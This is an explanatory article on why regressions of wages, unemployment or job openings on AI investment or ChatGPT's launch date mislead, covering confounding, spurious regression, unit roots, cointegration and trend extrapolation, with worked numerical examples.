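# What macroeconomic time series can show about AI's effects on jobs and wages

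## Why economists look for AI in economy-wide data

Macroeconomic time series measure a whole economy at regular intervals, such as the monthly unemployment rate, quarterly average pay or annual employment. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have searched these series for signs that artificial intelligence (AI) is destroying jobs, creating them or changing wages. The signs so far are faint. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe an investment boom alongside labor market effects that "remain concentrated and have not yet broadened in the aggregate".

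Faint signs of AI in economy-wide data could mean that AI has done little so far, or that it has had large effects that cancel out. Economists often try to settle this by fitting a line between some measure of AI and wages or unemployment, then treating the slope as AI's effect. Most of the problems with this method come from interpreting the slope that way.

### The equation and what b would have to mean

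The simplest version is:

outcome(t) = a + b × AI(t) + error(t)

Here t is a period, for example a quarter. The outcome is a labor market series such as the unemployment rate, and AI(t) is the AI measure, the series that stands in for AI. The error is the combined effect of everything else that moved the outcome in that period. A regression picks the a and b that bring the line closest to the observed points, by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. It is called an aggregate regression when each point is a whole economy in one period.

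Suppose AI(t) is spending in tens of billions of dollars, the outcome is unemployment in percent, and b comes out at 0.1. Then quarters with $10 billion more AI spending had, on average, unemployment 0.1 points higher. That is a correct description of the past. For b to be AI's effect, it would have to answer another question: if spending in some quarter had been $10 billion higher, and nothing else had changed except as a result, how much would unemployment have moved? The two answers agree only if nothing in the error moves together with AI(t). In symbols:

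fitted slope = true effect + covariance(AI, error) / variance(AI)

The second term can easily make up the whole slope. Suppose AI has no effect on unemployment, but each extra $10 billion of spending happens to come with interest rates half a point higher, and each point on interest rates adds 0.2 points to unemployment. The fitted slope is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, all of it due to interest rates. Interest rates are a confounder here, meaning they move both the AI measure and the labor outcome. Confounding is a real concern because Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out.

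The "true effect" in that formula is the difference between actual wages or employment and the counterfactual, which is what they would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. Suppose a call center had 100 staff last year, installed a chatbot and now has 90. If a slump in orders would have cut staff to 85 without the chatbot, the chatbot saved five jobs, even though employment fell by ten.

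Causation can also run from the labor market to the technology. Firms that cannot find workers, or must pay a lot for them, have more reason to buy machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, suggest that firms in Germany, Japan and South Korea automated in response to a shortage of middle-aged production workers. Such a country would have both high wages and heavy automation even if the machines had no effect on wages.

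Identification is the argument that a coefficient measures the effect of AI and not of something that changed along with it. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) make such an argument for individual firms in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. Because firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't, the paper uses a source of AI adoption meant to be unrelated to a firm's own prospects, the growth in AI graduates from the universities where each firm had historically recruited. A firm whose usual universities produced more AI specialists could adopt AI more cheaply. Researchers can check this argument, which fails if those universities also supplied something else that made firms grow.

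Such a push is much harder to find for a whole country. Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, explain why with the interest rate cuts of 2008. The Federal Reserve cut rates because the economy was weakening, so a regression of output on interest rates from that period would suggest that rate cuts shrink output. They write that "the Federal Reserve does not randomize when setting interest rates", and nobody randomizes AI investment either. Researchers also have only one United States to study, and fewer than twenty quarters have passed since ChatGPT's release. Two rising series will also correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, a problem economists call spurious regression.

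### Why theory doesn't settle the sign

Economic theory does not imply that AI must lower employment, so a positive b does not by itself mean the regression is wrong. The usual framework, from Acemoglu and Restrepo, treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or capital (machines and software). In this framework, AI can affect the demand for labor through three forces.

The displacement effect is the loss of work when capital takes over tasks that people used to do. Automatic switching displaced telephone operators, whose work was mostly connecting calls. The productivity effect raises demand for labor. Automation makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms want more labor for the remaining tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use the example of a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. It takes over a small part of the job and frees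 time for the rest, so demand for economists might even rise. Technology also creates new tasks for people, such as app development or database design. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and they report that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks changed.

The wage bill, or what employers pay for labor, equals value added times labor's share of it. An industry with value added of 100 and a labor share of 60 percent has a wage bill of 60. If automation cuts the labor share to 54 percent and value added rises by 5 percent, the wage bill falls to 56.7. If value added instead rises by 15 percent, the wage bill rises to 62.1. The break-even point is a gain of about 11 percent. Even with a gain of only 5 percent, new tasks that bring the labor share back up to 58 percent would lift the wage bill to 60.9.

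Mediocre automation is therefore worse for workers than brilliant automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those good enough to replace workers but not good enough to make production much cheaper. Their example in 2019 was automated customer service. The label probably fits current AI systems on some tasks but not others.

When American farms mechanized between about 1850 and 1870, labor's share of farm value added dropped from 33 to 17 percent. Labor demand in the whole economy still rose, because activity moved to industry, which used more labor and was adding new kinds of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement lowered US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.7 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent. These estimates are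 residuals, the part of each industry's change in labor share that the prices of labor and capital don't explain, so they could include other things, such as changes in firms' market power. But if they are roughly right, the net effect on the task mix in the postwar decades was almost zero despite a great deal of disruption, so a b close to zero is compatible with a great deal of disruption.

A fall in the wage bill can come through fewer jobs or lower pay, and the split depends on how workers respond, so a regression on employment alone may miss some or all of the effect. The sign of the effect may also change over time. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs* that the basic task models compare a before with an after and assume displaced workers move smoothly into other work, which leaves out the months real workers spend unemployed in between.

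### Why not just compare exposed and unexposed workers?

Sometimes an aggregate series is enough to show the effect of an economic shock. The US unemployment rate rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.8 percent in April, according to the Federal Reserve data file that accompanies the staff note, and economists did not need a regression to attribute the rise to the pandemic. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, suggests that AI may be less like COVID and more like the internet or trade with China, whose effects can be hidden by trade policy and the business cycle.

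So researchers often compare groups of occupations instead. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. They then test whether employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. If a rise in interest rates eliminates five jobs in each group, subtracting one group's change in employment from the other's removes that effect. This is an advantage over the aggregate regression, but the subtraction also removes any effect that AI has on both groups equally.

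Take 100 exposed and 100 unexposed workers, and three ways things might go after AI arrives:

| | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Change in exposed minus change in unexposed | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | | |
| Exposed jobs disappear | 90 | 100 | −10 | −10 |
| Unexposed jobs grow | 100 | 110 | −10 | +10 |
| Workers switch jobs | 90 | 110 | −20 | 0 |

The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is −10 whether the economy loses ten exposed jobs or gains ten unexposed ones. Unexposed jobs could plausibly grow. If AI makes legal or software services cheaper, customers spend some of the savings on restaurants and builders. If ten displaced workers move into unexposed jobs, the gap doubles to −20, but total employment doesn't change.

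Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The economist Benjamin Moll's lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* put it in one equation, here with employment in place of their example of government spending:

employment(i,t) = α + β × x(i,t) + γ × X(t) + error(i,t)

x(i,t) is how much AI reaches group i, and X(t) is the average of x over all groups. β is the effect of a group's own AI, and γ is the effect of the economy's overall level of AI on every group, for instance through customers' spending. A one-unit rise in X changes average employment by β + γ. A comparison between groups gives every period its own constant. Since X(t) is the same for every group in a period, that constant includes γ × X(t), and the comparison estimates only β. If x is 1 for the exposed workers in the table and 0 for the others, X is one half. When exposed jobs disappear, β is −10 and γ is 0.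 When unexposed jobs grow, β is still −10 but γ is +20, so γ × X adds ten jobs to each group.

A similar pattern appears in AI data. Hampole and colleagues found that within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed ones. Once they accounted for the faster growth of firms that adopted AI, the relative decline became a small relative gain. Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover AI from before ChatGPT. Even the corrected figure measures changes in occupations' shares of employment, so it doesn't show the effect on total employment.

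Estimating the national effect takes either a model of the whole economy or aggregate data. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, tried to combine regional comparisons with national time series. Their method gave little information about the national effect of government spending when they used yearly data for US states, but it gave a clear estimate of how stock market wealth affects national employment when they used quarterly county data. So the approach can work, but it needs a lot of data. A reliable estimate of the difference between more and less affected groups is not a substitute for the total effect, which is what a central bank needs to set interest rates or a government needs to budget for unemployment benefits.

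### What stands in for AI

Even with a perfect identification argument, researchers have to choose a data series for AI(t). The US national accounts have no line for AI, so researchers use stand-ins that measure very different things.

| AI measure | What it counts | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by large technology firms | Their purchases of property and equipment, including data centers, land and servers | Includes spending unrelated to AI; leaves out data centers that the firms lease |
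| Private AI investment | Money that venture funds and other private investors put into AI companies | A bet on later use |
| Patents | Inventions that patent texts or categories link to AI | No information on whether anyone uses the invention |
| News coverage | How often the press mentions AI | Measures attention, which can run far ahead of use |
| Surveys of use | Firms or workers who report using AI | Depends on the wording and on who answers |
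| Recorded use | Paid subscriptions or logged conversations with AI systems | Covers the customers of one company |

Data on capital spending are the easiest to get, and they show a steep rise. In the Federal Reserve file, quarterly spending by the major technology firms was about $15 billion at the start of 2019, $42 billion at the end of 2022 and $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But spending had nearly tripled before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and a small part of the later rise comes from adding CoreWeave, a data center company, to the group in 2024. One fix is to extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute any spending above it to AI. That trend line is a counterfactual too, and Soto and colleagues warn that it gets less reliable as the years pass.

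A plain count of patents mixes inventions that replace work with inventions that help people do it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, separated the two by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks. The patents they studied cover technology in general, not just AI, and workers' earnings grew more slowly after both kinds of invention.

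Surveys and usage records are the closest measures of AI adoption, meaning actual use by a firm or worker, but their estimates vary widely. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, collected estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 that range from 9 to 78 percent. Some of the spread comes from who is asked. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work that November. Some comes from how the question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking about any business function, and the share jumped from 10 to 17 percent. In a regression that didn't correct for the new wording, that jump would look like a sudden wave of adoption,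 even though only the question had changed. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, recorded paid AI subscriptions at 48 percent of its business customers in February 2026, but its customers aren't representative of US businesses.

The measures also cover different stages of AI's development and use. Patents and data centers tend to come years before the everyday use that could change hiring. In June 2026, after three years of surging investment, still only about 20 percent of the smallest firms and 38 percent of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI, according to the Census survey in the Federal Reserve file. A regression that pairs this quarter's data center spending with this quarter's wages therefore relates pay to a technology that most employers have not yet started to use.

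## Regressing wages on AI investment

Suppose AI investment grows 30 percent a year, real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) grow 1 percent a year, and neither has any influence on the other. Economists usually take logarithms of both series before running a regression, because steady percentage growth then becomes a straight line. The log of wages rises by ln(1.01) = 0.00995 each year, and the log of investment rises by ln(1.30) = 0.262. After t years:

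log wages = starting level + 0.00995 × t

log investment = starting level + 0.262 × t

Solving the second equation for t and substituting it into the first gives:

log wages = constant + (0.00995 / 0.262) × log investment

So a regression of log wages on log investment has a slope of 0.038, which is only the growth rate of wages divided by the growth rate of investment. Every point lies exactly on the line, so the R², the share of the variation in wages that the line accounts for, is 1. Reading the slope as AI's effect would lead to the unsupported conclusion that doubling AI investment raises wages by 2.7 percent.

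Any other series with steady growth would fit just as well. If cinema ticket prices rise 3 percent a year, a regression of log wages on log ticket prices has a slope of 0.34 and an R² of 1. A series that shrinks by 2 percent a year gives a negative slope and the same perfect fit.

The result also holds when growth varies randomly from period to period. *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration* (Whelan, 2011) shows that as two unrelated growing series get longer, the slope approaches the ratio of their average growth. In simulations with average growth of 0.2 and 0.1 per period, the slopes averaged 2.00 after 500 periods, and their t-values averaged 233. A t-value is the slope divided by its standard error, an estimate of how far the slope could be off by chance. Researchers usually call a slope statistically significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2, since chance alone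 should produce such values only 5 percent of the time.

In 1926 Udny Yule asked why unrelated time series can produce "nonsense correlations". His best-known chart shows the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both fell from 1866 to 1911, with a correlation of 0.95.

Using growth rates instead of levels removes the problem in this example. Wages grow 1 percent every year and investment grows 30 percent every year, so a plot of one growth rate against the other is a single point. A line through one point can have any slope, so the regression correctly gives no estimate, because two constant growth rates contain no information about whether one causes the other.

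### Actual investment figures, invented wages

Real investment series are messier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 13 annual figures for global corporate investment in AI, which rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $581.7 billion in 2025 but fell in 2022 and 2023. The totals cover mergers, minority stakes and share offerings as well as private funding rounds.

Regressing an invented wage series that grows by exactly 1 percent a year on these investment figures, in levels, gives a slope of 0.031, an R² of 0.92 and a t-value of 11.3. The invented wages have nothing to do with AI, so this link is false. The 1 percent pace is realistic, since US real hourly earnings rose 1.1 percent over 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

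A warning sign is that the residuals, the gaps between the wages and the fitted line, are autocorrelated, meaning that they resemble their neighbors. The invented wages are below the line in 2020 and 2021, when investment soared, and above it in 2023 and 2024, after investment had dropped. The usual measure of autocorrelation is the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 if each residual is unrelated to the last and close to 0 if each one nearly repeats the last. Here it is 0.86, which is below the R². The econometrician David Giles describes this pattern as typical of a spurious regression.

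Switching to year-to-year changes leaves 12 growth rates. Because the invented wages grow at the same rate every year, the slope is now exactly zero. With actual wages, the slope would depend on whether pay grew unusually fast in the years when AI investment did. That is more sensible to measure, but four years (2020, 2022, 2023 and 2025) account for 94 percent of the variation in investment growth. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, average pay jumped because layoffs fell mostly on low-paid workers, and in 2022 and 2023 interest rates were rising. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) warns that interest rates, investor sentiment and single large deals can all move the private part of this investment. Using growth rates therefore removes the shared trend but not the confounders.

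They also leave very little data. Suppose AI accounts for a tenth of wage growth, which makes the true slope about 0.0038. If other causes push wage growth up or down by 1 percentage point in a typical year, the standard error of the slope is about 0.009, more than twice the true slope. Getting a t-value of 2 would take about 250 years of similar data.

### Series that wander

A false finding can also arise without a steady trend. Many economic series behave at least roughly like a random walk, in which each value is the last value plus an unpredictable change. For example, if someone flips a coin repeatedly, adding a dollar for heads and subtracting one for tails, the running total can drift far from zero and stay there. If a second person does the same with another coin, the two totals will often seem to move together, or in opposite directions, for dozens of flips.

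Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this fools a regression. They simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks with 50 observations each, regressed one series in each pair on the other, and recorded the size of the t-value. If the ordinary rules held, about 95 of the 100 would have been below 2. Only 23 were. The average was 4.5 when it should have been about 0.8, and Granger and Newbold concluded that the cutoff for series like these should be 11.2. (The invented wages produced 11.3, so even that cutoff would not have caught them. They share a trend with investment, which the simulated series did not have.)

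In a second simulation of theirs, a regression on one unrelated random walk gave a false finding 76 percent of the time. With five unrelated random walks, it did so 96 percent of the time, with an average R² of 0.59. Using changes in the series instead of levels brought false findings down to between 2 and 10 percent, close to the 5 percent that the test allows. An economist who regresses wages on AI investment, with all series in levels, may therefore make the problem worse by adding five macroeconomic controls that behave like random walks.

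Granger and Newbold's real example has about as many observations as the AI series. It is another researcher's regression of UK consumption on the money stock and one category of spending for the 16 years from 1947 to 1962. The R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. (An R² that adjusts for the number of variables can be slightly below zero.) Granger and Newbold also calculated that two unrelated series of 20 observations, each keeping nine tenths of its previous value at every step, have an expected R² of 0.47. The quarterly record since ChatGPT's release has no more than 20 observations.

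Collecting more data doesn't fix this. Phillips (1985), in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, proved that for independent random walks the t-value has no stable distribution and keeps growing as the sample gets longer, while the Durbin-Watson statistic goes to zero. Giles illustrates this with a simulated pair of series in which the t-value was above 7 with 200 observations and above 212 with 49,000. A result that gets stronger with more data is usually reassuring, but here it should get stronger even when the series are unrelated.

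Adding time as a variable would account for the trend in the invented wages, which follow a fixed line. Giles points out that this doesn't work for random walks, because their apparent trends are accidental and follow no fixed line. It is also hard to tell which kind of series one has, because standard tests distinguish poorly between a fixed trend and a random walk (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988, *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*).

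A series can also produce false findings without being a full random walk. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, simulated unrelated series that always return to their average, but slowly. When each value carried over three quarters of the one before, about 30 percent of regressions gave a false finding. When it carried over nine tenths, about half did. Sample size made almost no difference. A common adjustment that widens the standard errors helped, but with 100 observations and a carryover of nine tenths, it only cut false findings from 52 to 31 percent. Unemployment probably returns slowly to its average too, so regressions that use it can also give false findings.

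### Unit roots, differencing and cointegration

The standard advice is to check whether the series wander before deciding what to do with them. Economists write a series as:

y(t) = ρ × y(t−1) + shock(t)

If ρ is 1, every shock stays in the series forever and the series is a random walk. This is called a unit root. If ρ is 0.8, a fifth of what remains of a shock fades each year, so about half is gone after three years. The test that the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed starts by subtracting y(t−1) from both sides:

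y(t) − y(t−1) = (ρ − 1) × y(t−1) + shock(t)

The researcher then regresses this year's change on last year's level. In a series that returns to its average, high values tend to be followed by falls, so the coefficient is negative. In a random walk the true coefficient is zero, but the estimate is often negative by chance, so the researcher can rule out a unit root only if the t-value is below about −3.

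Thirteen annual figures give only 12 changes. If the true ρ is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is roughly the square root of (1 − 0.8²)/12, or 0.17. The distance between 0.8 and 1 is 0.2, barely more than one standard error, and rejecting a unit root requires about three. By this rough calculation, that would take about 80 years of data. So a researcher with 13 years of AI investment data will usually fail to reject a unit root whether or not the series has one.

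Monthly data don't help much. They would turn 13 years into 156 observations, but a series that keeps 80 percent of its distance from its average after a year keeps about 98 percent after a month. Because 0.98 is closer to 1, the gap is still only about 1.2 standard errors. The number of years covered matters most, because it determines how many times the series could have returned to its average.

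If a series has a unit root, the simplest remedy is differencing, which means replacing each value with its change since the previous period. The changes in a random walk are just the shocks, which don't wander. Granger and Newbold recommended differencing by default for highly autocorrelated series, but they didn't think it would solve every problem, and suggested running the regression with and without differencing and interpreting the results together.

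Differencing, however, discards any lasting link between the levels. Suppose AI investment raises wages, but only after firms have spent five years reorganizing around it. A regression of this year's wage growth on this year's investment growth would miss the effect. A cointegration test looks for the lasting link directly. Two wandering series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them, such as log wages − b × log investment, doesn't wander. Gold prices in London and New York are an example, since each wanders but traders close any large gap between them.

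To test for cointegration, a researcher regresses one series on the other in levels and runs the unit-root test on the residuals. If the residuals also have a unit root, the regression was spurious. Whelan warns that the unit-root test needs special critical values when it is run on residuals, because the regression chooses the line that makes them look as stationary as possible.

If the series pass, the regression in levels is legitimate after all, and even unusually accurate. In an ordinary regression the error in the slope shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and with cointegrated series it shrinks with the sample size itself. The researcher can then estimate how the gap closes:

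change in log wages(t) = constant + θ × gap(t−1) + recent changes in both series + error(t)

Here the gap is how far wages are above the level implied by their long-run relation with investment, and its coefficient θ should be zero or negative. If θ is −0.3 and wages are 2 percent above that level, the gap lowers wage growth by 0.6 percentage points in the next year.

All of this relies on the same unit-root test. With only 13 years of data, a gap that closes by a fifth each year is hard to distinguish from one that never closes, so the method is weakest on the short series for which AI researchers most need it. Estimators for cointegrated series, used in some country studies of AI and unemployment, need long spans of data too. Wages and AI investment could also be cointegrated without either affecting the other, if rising productivity across the economy lifted both.

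### Is the problem itself spurious?

McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, thinks that economists worry too much about this. In McCallum's own simulations of unrelated random walks with 50 observations, 99.5 percent of the regressions had a Durbin-Watson statistic below 1. Anyone with basic training would see that and fix it. The standard fix assumes that each error is a fraction of the last error plus a fresh shock, and estimates that fraction along with the slope. McCallum ran 10,000 simulations for each sample size, with a test that should give a false finding 5 percent of the time:

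| Observations | False findings, plain regression | False findings, after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 77% | 6.6% |
| 250 | 85% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 5.3% |

A spurious regression in a published paper is usually a sign of carelessness, and unit roots in both series are not enough reason to dismiss a time series result. A regression of wages on AI investment deserves a closer look if it checks for autocorrelation and corrects for it, but little trust if it reports no check.

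It is unclear how much of this carries over to the 13 annual figures on AI. McCallum's smallest sample has 50 observations, and even there the rate of false findings is almost double what it should be. For series that mix a random walk with short-lived noise, the rate at 50 observations was still 13.5 percent after a more elaborate correction. Granger and colleagues consider such corrections patchwork and prefer to add past values of both series to the regression. Adding two past years of each would leave 11 usable observations to estimate six coefficients.

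The other gap is that McCallum's random walks have no upward trend, while wages and AI investment do. When errors are very persistent, the correction comes close to a regression of changes on changes, which can attribute average wage growth to AI investment if it has no constant. For example, regressing the invented wages, which grow a steady 1 percent, on the 12 actual growth rates of AI investment gives a slope of 0.015 without a constant and zero with one. The shared trend can therefore still affect the corrected estimate unless the researcher also includes a trend in the original regression.

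McCallum also says the argument assumes that the regression includes the right variables, and calls omitted variables "an important but distinct matter". They are probably the main problem in the AI case, because a confounder such as interest rates can move both wages and AI investment while the residuals look fine.

### Building AI is work too

Even with 500 years of data, well-behaved residuals and no confounders, the slope b would combine the jobs and pay that come from building AI with the effects of using it. AI investment includes spending on construction, chips and power, and building a data center employs electricians whether or not anyone ever uses the AI that runs in it. Most people want to know the effects of using AI, which could easily have the opposite sign.

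The investment is large enough to matter for the whole economy. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $412 billion in capital investments in 2025, or 1.31 percent of US GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Private data center construction rose from an annual rate of $14 billion in December 2022 to $59 billion in May 2026, Soto and colleagues report.

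How much of this reaches the US economy depends on imports, since factories abroad make many of the chips and servers. Soto and colleagues add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers to GDP growth, then subtract the drag from net imports of computers and parts:

| | Contribution before imports | Drag from net imports | Net contribution to annualized GDP growth |
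|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.61 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.45 points | 0.73 points |

The net figure rose fivefold in one quarter. These categories include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on ordinary office computers, and Soto and colleagues call the calculation a rough picture. Still, it illustrates a problem for the regression. Similar amounts of AI spending in two quarters can have very different effects on American jobs, depending on how much of the equipment was imported.

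*How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, gives a higher estimate, at over a percentage point of GDP growth. This figure combines capital spending with the extra consumer spending that comes from AI raising the value of people's shares. If a restaurant hires a waiter because its customers feel richer from those gains, AI has added a job that would not appear in surveys of AI use or data center payrolls. EPI expects both kinds of spending to be fragile, because a fall in share prices would cut consumption and probably much of the construction as well.

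The most direct estimates for jobs come from the bank Goldman Sachs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's estimate that construction employment exposed to data centers has risen 319,000 above trend since 2022, or about 0.2 percent of all US payroll jobs. The estimate depends on what the bank's economists assume construction would have done otherwise, so it isn't a headcount of people building data centers. An earlier Goldman Sachs estimate was 216,000, with above-trend hiring among electrical contractors and heating and cooling contractors.

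These jobs also changed the bank's estimate of AI's total effect. Goldman Sachs first estimated that AI had lowered US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. It cautioned that the true effect was probably smaller because the figures didn't fully capture data center hiring. By June 2026 the estimated net loss had fallen by almost a third, to about 11,000 jobs a month. Fortune (2026) attributes the improvement almost entirely to construction hiring, which is unrelated to how people use AI, with little sign that AI was replacing fewer office workers.

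The two effects can cancel out completely in a regression. Lichtenberg also reports that AI hardware investment in the US national accounts is $697 billion above its 2022 level. Dividing the 319,000 jobs by that gives about 46,000 construction jobs for every extra $100 billion of annual investment. If AI tools had eliminated 46,000 office jobs for every extra $100 billion over the same period, a regression of total employment on AI investment would give a slope of zero, even though more than 600,000 jobs had appeared or disappeared. Similarly, competition for electricians could raise average pay while AI lowered the pay of copywriters.

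One could try to separate the effects of building computing capacity from the effects of using it by giving each its own variable in the regression. The jobs from building depend on this year's investment, whereas the effects of use depend more on the total capacity firms have built so far and on how many people have learned to use it. But both series have risen steeply since 2022, so a regression with a handful of annual figures can hardly separate their effects.

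AI investment and AI use will probably stop rising together when the boom slows. Construction jobs end when a data center is finished, but the data center keeps running. Employment could then fall because of less building while AI use keeps spreading, and an estimate of b from the boom would not reflect that.

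## Job openings, share prices and white-collar jobs since ChatGPT

Some of the most widely shared evidence about AI and jobs includes no measure of AI. People take a labor market series, mark a date on it, usually ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and attribute whatever happened afterwards to AI. In an aggregate regression, this makes AI(t) a variable that is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. This avoids having to decide what counts as AI investment or use, but b then includes the effect of everything else that changed after November 2022.

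The best-known example is a chart that spread on social media in October 2025, often described as the scariest chart in the world. It showed that the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large US companies, had risen more than 70 percent since ChatGPT came out, while US job openings had fallen about 30 percent. People who found it scary took it to mean that AI was making investors rich and workers unnecessary.

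The chart's figures are roughly right. Smith (2025), in *Since ChatGPT launched, job openings are down 30%*, reports that the S&P 500 rose from about 3,840 in November 2022 to 6,688 in September 2025, and that employers had 7.18 million openings in August 2025. In the best-known reply to the chart, *Is This the New 'Scariest Chart in the World'?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2025) agrees that the split between share prices and openings is unusual, because the two had mostly risen and fallen together since the government's monthly survey of openings began. But that survey only goes back to 2000, and the United States has had three recessions since then, so the earlier pattern rests on very few cycles.

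### The fall in openings began before ChatGPT

Thompson's main objection is that openings peaked in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch and in the same month that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms invest less, households spend less and employers have less reason to hire.

Part of the fall in job openings came before the launch. Fortune (2025) puts the peak at 12.1 million openings. (Smith gives 11.5 million, probably an early estimate that the government later revised.) Thompson's 33 percent drop since November 2022 implies that there were about 10.7 million when ChatGPT came out, so openings had already fallen by 1.4 million, more than a quarter of the total fall to August 2025. They also fell faster before the launch (about 170,000 a month) than after it (about 110,000 a month).

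This rules out ChatGPT as the cause of the early decline but is weaker evidence about the later decline, since a fall that starts for one reason can continue for another. The Federal Reserve last raised interest rates in July 2023, and openings kept falling for more than two years afterward. High rates can hold back hiring for as long as they stay high, so they could still explain the later decline. AI could also have gradually replaced interest rates as the main cause.

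Thompson also compared sectors, since a fall caused by AI should be largest in the sectors closest to it. Preston Mui, an economist at the research group Employ America, found that openings fell least in the information sector, which includes software companies, and most in manufacturing, construction and energy extraction. Thompson concludes that the decline is "almost certainly" more about monetary, trade and immigration policy than about AI.

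The sector test has several weaknesses. The information sector also includes publishers, film studios and phone companies, while many of the office jobs that AI could affect, such as bookkeeping and customer service, are in other sectors. Software companies were also hiring people to build AI, which could hide a fall in their demand for other staff. And because the test compares sectors with each other, it can't detect an effect shared by all of them. The result for construction is more informative. Smith reports that construction openings fell nearly 40 percent in the year to October 2024. That was during the data center boom and before the tariffs of 2025, so high interest rates are a more likely cause than AI or trade policy.

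A few companies account for most of the rise in the share price line. The bank JPMorgan estimated that AI-related shares produced 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns after November 2022, which would leave all the other companies in the index with about 18 points of a 74 percent rise. Share prices also depend on the profits investors expect large companies to make worldwide, sometimes many years ahead, whereas job openings count current vacancies at every kind of US employer, including restaurants, hospitals and schools. If investors become very optimistic about 30 companies while restaurants struggle with high interest rates, the two lines will separate even if AI hasn't replaced any workers.

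### Extending a trend past a date

The method behind this kind of claim is an interrupted time series. A researcher fits a trend to the data before some event, extends the trend past the event, and counts the gap between the extended trend and the actual data as the event's effect. As a regression:

outcome(t) = a + g × t + c × after(t) + d × after(t) × (t − T) + error(t)

T is the date of the event, and after(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. The trend's growth before the event is g, any sudden jump at the event is c, and the change in growth afterwards is d. The estimated effect at a later date t is c + d × (t − T).

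This can work very well. If a hospital has had about 20 infections a month for five years, introduces a new cleaning rule one Monday and has 8 infections a month from then on, the rule probably caused the drop. The old trend was stable, the rule took effect on a known day, and little else is likely to have changed that week.

ChatGPT's launch fits none of these criteria well. Employers started using AI at different times, and three and a half years after the launch most firms still weren't using it, according to the Census survey. A researcher could defend a start date of November 2022, early 2023 (when companies began buying AI tools), or some later point when the tools became good enough to do whole tasks, and each would give a different estimate.

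The old trend in job openings wasn't stable either, so extending it gives an unreliable estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The openings rate is openings as a percentage of all jobs, filled and unfilled. A chart of the official data in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) shows the rate rising from 4.8 percent in January 2021 to 7.5 percent in March 2022. Extending that trend to October 2026 gives a rate of about 18 percent, but the actual rate was 4.6 percent. Attributing the whole gap to ChatGPT would mean that it eliminated about three quarters of all openings.

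Starting from the peak gives the opposite answer. If openings had kept falling as fast as they did between March and November 2022, there would have been about 5 million in August 2025. There were 7.2 million, so by this method ChatGPT created more than 2 million openings. Both answers are implausible. They come from the same method and series, and differ only in the base period, the stretch of data used to set the trend.

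### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which does research on the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a more careful estimate in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would predict.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates the shortfall in white-collar jobs by extending the 2005 to 2019 employment trend to the present. The trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is about 31.9 million, or 4.5 percent less. The calculation does not include AI. Because the base period ends three years before ChatGPT's launch, the gap includes the effects of the pandemic and the recovery as well as any effects of AI.

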